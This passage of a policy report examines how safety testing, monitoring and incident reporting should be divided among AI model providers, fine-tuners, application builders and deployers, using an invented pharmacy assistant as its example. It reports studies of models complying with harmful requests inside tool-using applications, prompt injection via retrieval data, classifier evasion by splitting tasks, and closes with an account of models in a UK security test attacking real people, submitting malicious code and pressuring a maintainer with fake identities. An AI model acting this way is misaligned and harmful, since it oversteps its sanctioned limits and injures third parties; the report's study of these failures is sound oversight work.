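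Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and duties for the original providers. If modified models still cause enough harm, they recommend adding direct duties for a small group of modifiers. This group would include companies that modified a regulated model and either knowingly or intentionally altered its safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to believe that the risk might have become unacceptable. Those reasons would include a warning from the provider or the use of a substantial amount of compute. Each company would have to register with an authority and show either that the risk was acceptable or that the company had dealt with the risk.

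This is a better threshold than compute alone because it covers a company that deliberately removes safeguards with very little training. Its weakness is the word "knowingly". A fine-tuner that damages the safeguards by accident and never tests them would have no duties unless it had some other reason to suspect a problem, so the rule would discourage testing. Requiring every fine-tuner of a regulated model to run a short standard test of its safeguards would close this gap at little cost, particularly if the original provider supplied the test.

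### Four modifications

Both kinds of threshold can be applied to common changes:

| Change | Threshold based on compute | Threshold based on what changed |
|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt | No new duties | Duties if the prompt gives the product a new purpose or weakens a safeguard |
| Retrieval from a database | No new duties | Duties for the connection and the data |
| Light fine-tuning | No new duties | Depends on tests before and after |
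| Removing safeguards from an open-weight model | Usually no new duties | Duties in every case |

A system prompt contains the standing instructions that an application builder gives a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count a new prompt as a change to the model, since its parameters stay the same. Williams and colleagues define modification to include changes made from outside the model, and note that people have used prompts to override the safeguards of several leading models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) warns that current definitions don't make clear where a model ends and the surrounding system begins, which makes it harder to decide who has the provider's duties.

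For the pharmacy assistant, the purpose of the prompt matters more than this boundary. If the pharmacy chain changed the prompt to shorten the answers, it would normally take on no new duties. If it told an assistant designed to check adults' prescriptions to recommend doses for children, it would give the product a new purpose. Once the high-risk rules apply, that change could make the chain the provider of the system, even if it altered only one sentence of the prompt.

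Retrieval means the software looks up documents or records and adds them to the model's input. This also doesn't change the parameters, but it makes the product depend on something the model provider may not have assessed. An outdated drug database can lead a good model to give a dangerous answer, and someone who can write to the database may be able to plant instructions that the model follows. The company that adds the connection should be responsible for both risks, since the model provider doesn't know which database it chose. Routine updates to the database shouldn't count as new modifications if that company planned and assessed the update procedure.

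Light fine-tuning is the hardest case because nobody can tell from the amount of training, or from harmless-looking data, whether the safeguards still work. The pharmacy assistant's fine-tuner is far below the Commission's threshold. As the AI Act now works, the application builder would be responsible for the finished assistant but might not be told that the fine-tuning had weakened the model. The fine-tuner should compare the safeguards before and after training and give the builder the results. If the safeguards haven't changed, the builder can keep relying on the original provider's safety tests. If they are weaker, the fine-tuner should repair them or take responsibility for the difference.

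Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is, in principle, the clearest case for holding the modifier responsible. The modifier knows exactly what it has changed, and the original provider's safety results no longer describe the model. But removing safeguards may take only a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below the one-third figure. Because that figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the modifier becomes a provider when the removal significantly changes the model's systemic risk. Its FAQ makes that argument harder by presenting the figure as the condition for becoming a provider.

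Even a better threshold would miss some of these modifiers. The Act's duties for model providers apply to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads an altered model for free may have no duties. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* lists non-commercial models and fine-tuning among the areas where the rules may leave loopholes. Someone who alters a model anonymously or to commit a crime is also unlikely to register with an authority.

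A licence that forbids removing the safeguards wouldn't stop such a person, and the original provider could lose its open-source exemption by using one. The Commission requires a free and open-source licence to let anyone alter the model without restrictions, although it accepts proportionate safety terms that limit dangerous uses. The original provider therefore has to find out before release how easily others can remove the safeguards and how dangerous the model would be without them. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider can still keep the model on its own servers.

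## Who should test what before release

Before release, a model provider can test what its model would do without safeguards, but it can't find out what a pharmacist will do with the model's answers. The pharmacy chain that employs the pharmacist can observe that, though it usually can't inspect the model. Evaluation therefore takes several companies, and each needs information from the others.

### Three levels of evaluation

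Companies can test the foundation model alone, the model after fine-tuning, and the finished application with its instructions, data, tools and users. Testing the model without the application is like testing a car part on a workbench instead of testing the whole car.

The hypothetical pharmacy assistant could pass tests at one level and fail at the next. Warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause serious bleeding if a patient also takes the painkiller ibuprofen. The foundation model and the fine-tuned model both answer correctly about this pair. But the application fetches only prescriptions from the chain's own branches, and the patient got the warfarin from a hospital. The record the model receives therefore lists no other medicines, and the model reports no conflict. Even if the model had the full record and issued a warning, a pharmacist who had dismissed thirty trivial warnings that morning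 might dismiss this one too.

Suppose the model recognises 99% of dangerous pairs, the software fetches the full record 95% of the time, and pharmacists act on 80% of the warnings. If these failures are independent, the assistant prevents about 75% of the errors (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80). A model that recognised every dangerous pair would raise that to only 76%.

### How much the results change

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first alone and then inside five applications for scientists. The applications added instructions, tools and extra steps but left the models' parameters unchanged. GPT-5.2 alone complied with 2% of the requests. Inside three of the applications it complied with 20%, 24% and 72%, while the other two made almost no difference. GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models,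 did not comply more often inside any of the applications than it did alone.

That improvement disappeared when an automated attacker kept rewording the requests. GPT-6-Luna then complied with 2% of them on its own and with 8% to 30% inside the applications. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, so the exact percentages depend on its judgement.

A model that refuses a request in chat may still carry it out when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, took harmful requests that five open-weight models had refused in chat and made matching requests with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of these led to an unsafe action, such as requesting protected data. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a smaller effect in models that also process images. Tools raised their rate of failing to refuse by 5.7 percentage points on average,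 and from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The application builder's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models in six regulated fields, mostly with requests that tried to get round the safeguards. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden actions in 31% of runs. This rose to 73% with instructions to check authorisation first, and fell to 16% with instructions to use its tools proactively. In the pharmaceutical scenarios, the six models averaged 33% with neutral instructions, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 90%. Some of the differences between models reflect how often they use tools, since a model that uses no tools can't take a forbidden action.

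An application can also be safer than its model. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5, given tools but no added safety layer, never refused the harmful tasks in one test. Adding a safety check and an explicit way to refuse raised refusals to over 90% without retraining. A builder whose application fails a test may therefore be able to fix it without the provider's help.

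Results change again when real people use the models. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical problems and were asked what might be wrong. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group that mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge. Tests with exam questions and simulated patients did not predict how poorly people would do with the models.

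The models in that trial, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and pharmacists should be better than the public at describing a case and judging an answer. But newer products have problems too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to an emergency department, for more than half of the emergencies.

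Different tests of the same application can also disagree. NIST, the US standards institute, ran a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application answered a fixed list of questions, faced testers who tried to make it break its rules, and helped people with realistic tasks. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications. These are the expert annotators' ratings, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

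| Application | Fixed questions | Deliberate attacks | Realistic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| TV guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

The fixed questions made the travel planner look safer than it was in realistic use and made the meal planner look more dangerous. The annotators rated a few extra points in the other two tests, but the pattern holds for the five points they rated in every test. The fixed lists contained only three to eight questions, which may partly explain the disagreement. A provider's short list of questions would be an equally poor guide to how an application will behave in a pharmacy.

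### Faults that arise between components

Neumann and Singh argue that current evaluations miss how components affect each other. Tests of foundation models usually examine the model alone, or vary one component and hold the rest constant. Tests of finished applications may catch a fault but often can't show which combination of components caused it. Their paper offers an argument and a literature review, with no new measurements.

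The experiments with scientific applications support both parts of the argument. The same model behaved differently across applications, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the instructions, the tools or the repeated steps caused the differences.

Testing an application's intermediate steps can help locate a fault. In a pilot in Singapore, 16 specialist firms tested 17 real applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). One application, at Changi General Hospital, summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks. The testing firm Softserve compared the recommendations with a doctor's answers. It also checked the facts the model had extracted from the reports and worked out which recommendation those facts implied under the medical guideline. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the fault is in the step from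 facts to recommendation.

The builder of the pharmacy assistant could likewise check whether the software fetched the warfarin prescription before testing whether the model interpreted it correctly.

### What each company can test

The provider knows the training data, so it can check whether the model has already seen the test questions, which would inflate its score. It can also test versions of the model without safeguards. This matters because the finished model may refuse a request that it would answer once someone bypassed the safeguards. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), a US government report, quotes the research group ARC as saying that a thorough test for dangerous capabilities must include access to fine-tuning.

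With a hosted model, only the provider can examine the model's internal signals. Gupta and colleagues found a signal linked to refusal that was weaker when a model was about to take an unsafe action. In pairs of one safe and one unsafe run, this signal correctly distinguished the unsafe one 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of unsafe actions in most of the models, so the signal is more useful for finding problems than for fixing them.

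Besides comparing the safeguards before and after training, the fine-tuner should test whether the model both recognises and applies new knowledge. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested 14 models on revised medical knowledge. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision 98.0% of the time but fully applied it only 77.9% of the time. A fine-tuner that asked only whether its model knew about a new dose limit would miss most of these failures.

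The application builder has the real tools the model will use and decides what the model may do with them. In some of Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, software blocked forbidden actions. With this blocking, the models leaked less personal data but attempted the forbidden actions about as often as without it. The builder therefore has to test the permission controls and can't assume that the model will stop attempting forbidden actions.

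The deployer can test a system with its real users and procedures. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, failures Anthropic was unlikely to discover by testing with its own staff.

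Deployers should measure the quality of the product's output, not only whether people like it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people gave the medical answers of three chatbots about equal ratings, while five physicians found clear differences in quality.

### Who should write the tests

Most proposals give application builders more of this work. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency wrote its own list of risks and 1,600 basic test prompts, then added common attack techniques to produce 33,600 harder ones. The agency used the prompts to test two public chatbots before launch, which gave the chatbots' developers time to fix the problems found. Goh and colleagues warn that such tests could shift the burden away from the makers of the most capable models, and say the tests should complement the makers'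 own.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lets each organisation set its own pass mark. This makes sense because a medical tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service, but a builder in a hurry could set the mark too low. The company buying the application should therefore agree to the mark before anyone sees the results.

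IMDA is also developing shared tests for common needs, such as knowledge of Singapore's law. Pharmacies could use similar tests. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) presents RxBench, a test of prescription review, because no standard one existed.

Responsibility for writing tests is best divided by how many products each test applies to. Providers should write tests for dangers that exist regardless of what is built on the model, such as help with weapons. A professional body or regulator could maintain a shared set of dangerous prescriptions to test all pharmacy products, so that each builder doesn't have to hire pharmacists to write the same questions. The builder would add tests for its own tools, and the deployer would add tests for its own staff.

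Shared tests won't cover everything. The testers in Singapore rarely used standard tests except to check for offensive or harmful content, and in 13 of the 17 cases they struggled to find or create suitable test data.

### What the companies have to give each other

A test result is useful to a buyer only if the buyer knows how the seller obtained it. Organisations test under different conditions and count failures differently, which makes safety results hard to compare, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). For example, Lee and colleagues asked each direct question three times and counted a failure if any of the answers was harmful. If a model fails 10% of the time on each independent attempt, a company using this method would report a 27% failure rate, while a company that asks each question once would report 10%.

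NIST reports that government testers in a joint exercise found that even small differences in the model version or test settings could have a large effect on the results. The provider should therefore state the model version, instructions, tools, number of attempts and scoring method it used. It should also share the less sensitive test questions so that the builder can run them on the finished application and see what has changed.

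The buyer's own testers also need access. Goh and colleagues recommend that developers make the whole application available through a single API, so testers can send it thousands of questions without seeing how it works. In the Singapore pilot, at least two testing firms used a staging environment, a copy of the product that customers don't use. The pharmacy chain could fill such a copy with invented patients.

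Companies need notice before a model changes because they can't always tell from its name that it has changed. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), a study of chatbots in dementia care, warns that the model names it lists, one of which ends in "latest", may not match the versions it tested in April 2026.

Repeating a test can be quick if a company has kept the questions. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) studied a tool that lets healthcare workers search databases in ordinary language. GPT-5.4 came out while the team was preparing the study, so they ran the same 45 questions five times each on it and on the older model. They switched to GPT-5.4 because it was more accurate on every measure and responded 44% faster on average.

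The builder needs both the time and the right to repeat its tests. If the provider's terms forbid attempts to bypass the safeguards, they should make an exception for agreed tests. Otherwise the builder could lose its account for checking whether its application is safe. The builder should also repeat the tests after changing its own instructions or tools, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

### Cost, secrecy and misuse

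The computing for all this testing is often cheap, but people's time costs more, and small companies may object that they can't afford the testing. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in API fees for roughly 17,500 runs, while many teams in the Singapore pilot spent 50 to 100 hours on one application. Some providers already give customers a reason to spend that time by covering their legal losses only if they run tests such as simulated attacks, according to JD Supra's *NIST Releases Overview of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

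Rare errors take many more test cases to find than common ones. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases. If an assistant passes 300 representative cases without a mistake, its builder can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000. A contributor to the AI Verify Foundation's report estimates that about 10,000 prompts would catch a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99% confidence, but the correct number is about 92,000. Builders should therefore share the cost of the test cases and concentrate on errors that could kill someone.

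Providers may not want to reveal their training data, and builders may not want to reveal their instructions. Confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions caused difficulties in five of the 17 cases in Singapore, and some testing firms were reluctant to publish their own methods. But a buyer can test a product through an API without learning these secrets. If that isn't enough, a trusted outside firm can see the confidential details, as Schnurr proposes.

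The objection about misuse is more serious, because a detailed account of how the safeguards fail is also a guide to defeating them. Neumann and Singh acknowledge this risk and suggest controlled disclosure. For example, the pharmacy assistant's builder needs to know that long patient records weaken the safeguards, but not the exact wording of a successful attack.

If the provider gives only a vague warning about an attack, the builder can't tell whether its filter stops that attack. The provider could instead run its secret attacks against the builder's application and report how many succeeded. This would take more of the provider's time, so it makes most sense for applications that can do serious harm.

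### Testing the pharmacy assistant

The rows below adapt the VDA responsibility matrix for car parts to these tests of the invented pharmacy assistant. The adaptation is original to this report, and no standards body has published or endorsed it. As in the VDA matrix, "approves" means accepting another company's result.

| Test | Model provider | Fine-tuner | Application builder | Pharmacy chain |
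|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model help make a biological weapon if someone removes its safeguards? | Does | Informed | Informed | – |
| Has fine-tuning weakened the safeguards? | Supports | Does | Approves | – |
| Does the model recognise dangerous pairs of medicines? | – | Does | Approves | Informed |
| Does the assistant give a safe answer when part of the patient's record is missing? | – | Supports | Does | Approves |
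| Can someone use the assistant to see or change another patient's record? | Supports | – | Does | Approves |
| Does the assistant still pass with a new model version? | Supports | Supports | Does | Informed |
| Do pharmacists notice the warnings and act on them? | – | – | Supports | Does |

Each row here assigns the test to only one company, unlike many rows of the VDA matrix. "Supports" must also refer to specific duties. In the second row, the provider supplies the safeguard test and access to the original model. In the sixth, it gives notice and keeps both versions available while the builder compares them.

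Only the provider can do the weapons test, because the model is on its servers and the other companies can't remove the safeguards. An authority or an independent laboratory would have to approve the result, since the other companies lack the expertise to judge it. If the model were open-weight, outsiders could repeat the test, but by then anyone could have downloaded the model.

Only the pharmacy chain can do the last test, because the result depends on how busy the branches are, how many other warnings appear and what the staff do when a customer is waiting. The chain could add invented prescriptions that contain dangerous drug combinations to the normal work of a few branches, and count how many the pharmacists stop. Someone would have to remove the invented prescriptions before anyone dispensed them.

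Little existing research could replace such a trial. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a review of AI in medication safety that found only one study in a real clinical setting. If the pharmacists in the trial ignored one serious warning in five, the chain could ask the builder to show fewer trivial warnings, or require a second pharmacist to approve any override of a serious one.

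## Who watches the system in use and who must report a failure

A trial in a few branches ends after some weeks, but the pharmacy chain may use the assistant for years. In that time the provider will replace the model, doctors will prescribe new drugs, and new staff will use the assistant differently. UN Regulation 155 addresses this problem in cars by requiring the carmaker to monitor a vehicle type until the last car is out of use. It is harder to name one company that could do the same for an AI product, because each company sees a different part of what happens.

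### What each company can see

How the model reaches the application builder decides how much the model provider can see.

| Arrangement | Model provider sees | Cloud company sees | Application builder sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider hosts the model | Requests and answers, if its contracts allow | Not involved | Its own requests and answers |
| A cloud company resells the model | Often only what the cloud company passes on | Requests and answers, if its contracts allow | Its own requests and answers |
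| The builder downloads the model | Nothing | At most, how much computing the builder rents | Its own requests and answers, and the model's internal signals |

In 2025, Amazon's documentation for Bedrock stated that the companies whose models Amazon resold had no access to customers' requests or the models' answers. A developer in that position has to rely on the cloud company to look for misuse.

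The application builder can observe the assistant most closely. It can log which records the software fetched, what instructions it sent with them and what the model replied. It can't see whether the pharmacist followed the advice or whether the patient fell ill. The pharmacy chain can find out both, but it may not know which model version produced the reply.

Logs matter more when the product is an agent that takes actions, since its final answer may not include everything it did. *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity?*, an article from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, advises organisations to start by passively monitoring their agents and then consider software that blocks unusual actions as they happen.

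### How providers look for misuse

A provider that hosts its model usually checks the traffic automatically. A classifier, a small model trained to recognise dangerous content, scores requests and answers. Software blocks the worst and passes doubtful ones to a stronger model or a human reviewer, who may look at what else the account has done. The provider can then warn the customer or close the account.

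In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers broke the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and told the model that they worked for a security firm. Anthropic spent about ten days tracing the campaign, and it closed the accounts and notified affected organisations. A company that saw only a few of the attackers' requests would have had little reason to suspect anything.

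This kind of monitoring wouldn't help the pharmacy, because the classifier is designed to detect bad intent and the pharmacist has none. A question about two medicines looks innocent, and so does a reply that they are safe together, even if that reply is wrong.

The builder therefore has to check the quality of the answers, usually by sampling. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and a pharmacist reviews 200 random answers a week, the review will catch a dangerous one in only about 18% of weeks. The builder would do better to concentrate the review on answers about patients who take drugs with severe interactions, such as warfarin.

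### When the provider keeps no data

Many business customers don't want a provider to keep their data. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept the content of API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers could get "zero data retention", under which it stored none of the content. The pharmacy chain would have good reasons to want this, since someone could steal any extra copy of a patient's record.

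A provider that stores nothing can still run a classifier while a request passes through, but it cannot review the request later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how much later review can matter. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' security tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into another organisation's systems. In August 2026, it found a fourth, from January, among transcripts that the search had missed.

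Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Without stored transcripts, Anthropic would probably not have learned of the January break-in unless the victim had noticed it.

But these transcripts came mostly from the company's own testing and training. A similar search through millions of patients' prescriptions would be a serious intrusion, even if it found errors. Stored logs can also reach people the user never expected to see them. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

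Providers can reduce the conflict by studying groups of conversations. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in 2024, sorts conversations by topic, removes private details and shows analysts only summaries of groups above a minimum size. It helped the company find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Such a summary could show that many people ask about painkillers, but not which patient got the wrong advice.

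It would be better for the companies closest to the patient to keep the pharmacy assistant's full logs. The application builder could store them under the pharmacy chain's control for a fixed period, and the provider could keep only the traffic its classifier flagged. If a pharmacist reported an error, the builder could remove the patient's name and send the provider that one case.

### One error in many pharmacies

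Suppose a model misses a dangerous drug combination once in every 100,000 checks. A pharmacy chain that makes 5,000 checks a day would see the error about once every 20 days, and its staff might treat each case as bad luck. If 40 chains of the same size used products built on the model, the error would occur about twice a day.

Only the provider is connected, directly or indirectly, to all 40 chains. But it can't detect the error in the traffic, because a missed combination looks like any other reply of "no conflict found". A pharmacist can recognise the error but sees only one case, so the pattern will be noticed only if the reports reach the provider and someone there compares them.

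An open-weight model has no central party to collect failure reports, so the 40 builders would have to send theirs to a body they all knew about.

### Who should give investigators the logs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used after an accident. They recommend that both developers and deployers keep such information and give it to investigators on request.

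It makes sense to ask both the model's developer and the company that builds on it to report a failure, because neither has all the evidence. The developer knows which model version ran and whether it had changed its filters, but an investigator with only the developer's logs might blame the model when the company's software had sent it an incomplete record.

A contract can settle access in advance. FPF recommends that contracts with AI vendors include audit rights and duties to notify the customer. A small builder is unlikely to win a right to inspect a large provider's logs, so relying on an independent investigator is more realistic.

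Anthropic arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its four incidents. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let its employees share confidential information with METR. The initial term was eight weeks. The wide access proved useful early, because Anthropic found the January incident while collecting transcripts for METR. But Anthropic signed the agreement voluntarily, and a provider with more to hide could decline, so a regulator would need the power to appoint the investigator.

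### Flaws, near misses and harms

Companies can't report failures consistently unless they agree on what to count:

- **Flaw:** a weakness that could cause harm. The assistant fails to recognise a blood thinner when the record lists it under a brand name.
- **Near miss:** the flaw affects a real case, but something prevents the harm. The assistant approves a dangerous prescription, and the pharmacist notices.
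- **Harm:** the patient takes the medicine and bleeds.

Near misses are valuable because they reveal the flaw before anyone is hurt, and they usually outnumber harms. They are also easy to ignore because the pharmacist has solved the problem, other customers are waiting, and a report takes time.

The EU's AI Act and Medical Device Regulation treat near misses differently. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly *leads to* death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Medical Device Regulation also covers an incident that *might have led* to death or a serious deterioration in health, so it may require a report even if the pharmacist catches the blood thinner in time.

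The medical definition suits AI products better, because whether a wrong answer harms someone often depends on luck or on how alert one employee was, and neither makes the product safer for the next person.

### Deadlines for digital products

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has the clearest timetable. Since 11 September 2026, the maker of a digital product has had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the product's security. According to *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs*, the maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

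Reporting in stages makes a fast deadline reasonable. A company rarely understands an attack after one day, but it can report that one is happening. The authorities can then start warning others while the company's engineers look for the cause.

The reports go through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must also inform affected users but, as Medam pointed out, does not have to inform the maker of a product that connects to its own.

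The Act does require some warnings to go up the supply chain. From December 2027, a maker that finds a vulnerability in a component it has built into its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. This is close to what AI products need, but the Act would cover few of the relevant cases. It excludes medical devices such as the pharmacy assistant. It treats an online service as part of a product only if the product's maker built the service or had it built, so it may not cover another company's hosted model. The reporting duty is also limited to security vulnerabilities, which don't include a tendency to confuse two medicines.

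There is also little experience with the deadlines. Medam, whose sources run to mid-October 2026, found no established case that had triggered them.

### Deadlines for AI

The AI rules divide reporting between the company that makes the model and the company that makes the product:

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | System provider | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
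| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model provider | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Device manufacturer | National medical device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat |

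All of these deadlines are upper limits. The deadline for high-risk AI systems, like the rest of the high-risk rules, doesn't apply yet. For AI systems that are medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches, and manufacturers report injuries under the medical device rules. Those rules already apply, so the builder of the pharmacy assistant would have to report a patient's poisoning as the device's manufacturer.

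For models with systemic risk, the voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A provider that signed the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

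SB 53 covers a much narrower set of events, which the law calls critical safety incidents. They include theft of the model's parameters or loss of control of the model, if either results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape control also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

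SB 53 would almost certainly not cover a case in which a model gave dangerous advice to one pharmacy patient. That limit is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but it means the California office will learn little about ordinary failures.

### Warnings between provider and customer

Under all four rules, reports go to an authority. Some also require companies to warn each other, but the duties do not extend beyond the application builder.

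The AI Act will require the deployer of a high-risk system to report a serious incident immediately to the system's provider, and then to the authority. A provider that finds its system doesn't meet the requirements must correct it and inform the deployers. The Medical Device Regulation likewise requires a manufacturer to send users a safety notice when it takes corrective action in the field. So the pharmacy chain and the builder of its assistant must tell each other about failures.

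No comparable rule requires builders and model providers to report incidents to each other, even for the most capable models. The provider of a model with systemic risk must report a serious incident to the AI Office, but it does not have to tell the thousands of builders whose products contain the model. The code of practice comes closest, because signatories agree to make it easier for builders and users to report incidents to them or to the authorities, but it does not oblige builders to do so.

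For high-risk systems, the builder could try to get both warnings into the written agreement under Article 25(4).

A legal duty to exchange warnings would cost companies little compared with most safety rules. The duty could be limited to errors that could cause serious harm and that the builder had either reproduced or couldn't explain by a fault in its own software. Providers might otherwise object that thousands of customers would report every odd answer. To avoid helping attackers, providers could describe the affected uses and the temporary remedy without publishing the attack, much as software companies do before a patch is ready.

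### Proposals for sharing flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a wider system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard form, and companies would promise not to take legal action against people who tested their models in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

The centre is the part of the proposal that would help a supply chain most. An attack that works on one provider's model often works on another's, and the person who discovers it may not know which products use either model. The fourth carmaker in the Bluetooth case needed someone to do what the centre would do. But the centre would need to know who uses which model, and companies would have to trust it with information about unfixed flaws. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 creates such a centre, so the proposal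 depends on companies joining voluntarily.

Companies in banking, carmaking and other industries exchange warnings about attacks with their competitors through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The car industry set up Auto-ISAC in 2015. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the Department of Homeland Security establish an AI-ISAC. The recommendation didn't create the centre or require anyone to report to it. FPF describes the plan as a set of high-level principles and notes that the United States has no single law on AI and cybersecurity.

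Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest model providers, agreed in 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This can help OpenAI learn from Google's experience. A firm that builds pharmacy software isn't a member and would hear of a flaw only if its provider chose to pass the warning on.

### A security test that reached real people

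In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven of them could break into a simulated network. It had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to see the models' full abilities.

AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions that models took outside the test against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

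AISI had no monitor watching the test itself. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not raise an alert until 28 July, when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI chose to give the models internet access and was responsible for monitoring how they used it. The institute acknowledges that it had accepted the risk for earlier models and didn't revisit the decision soon enough as models improved. Some misconfigured prompts also made the task wrongly appear impossible to solve within the rules. Application builders could make the same mistake as AISI by connecting a newer model to tools they approved for an older one without reassessing the risk.

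The test environment doesn't explain everything Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (23 October 2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. It also notes that AISI no longer enables internet access by default. Anthropic described the model's conduct as severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

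AISI published its own investigation the same day, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed the attack in a simulation cut off from the real internet. Before letting the model continue, they edited its summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of bounds and harm someone, but it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

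Mythos 5 was the worst case, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. A provider that tested its model only by asking it questions would have missed this.

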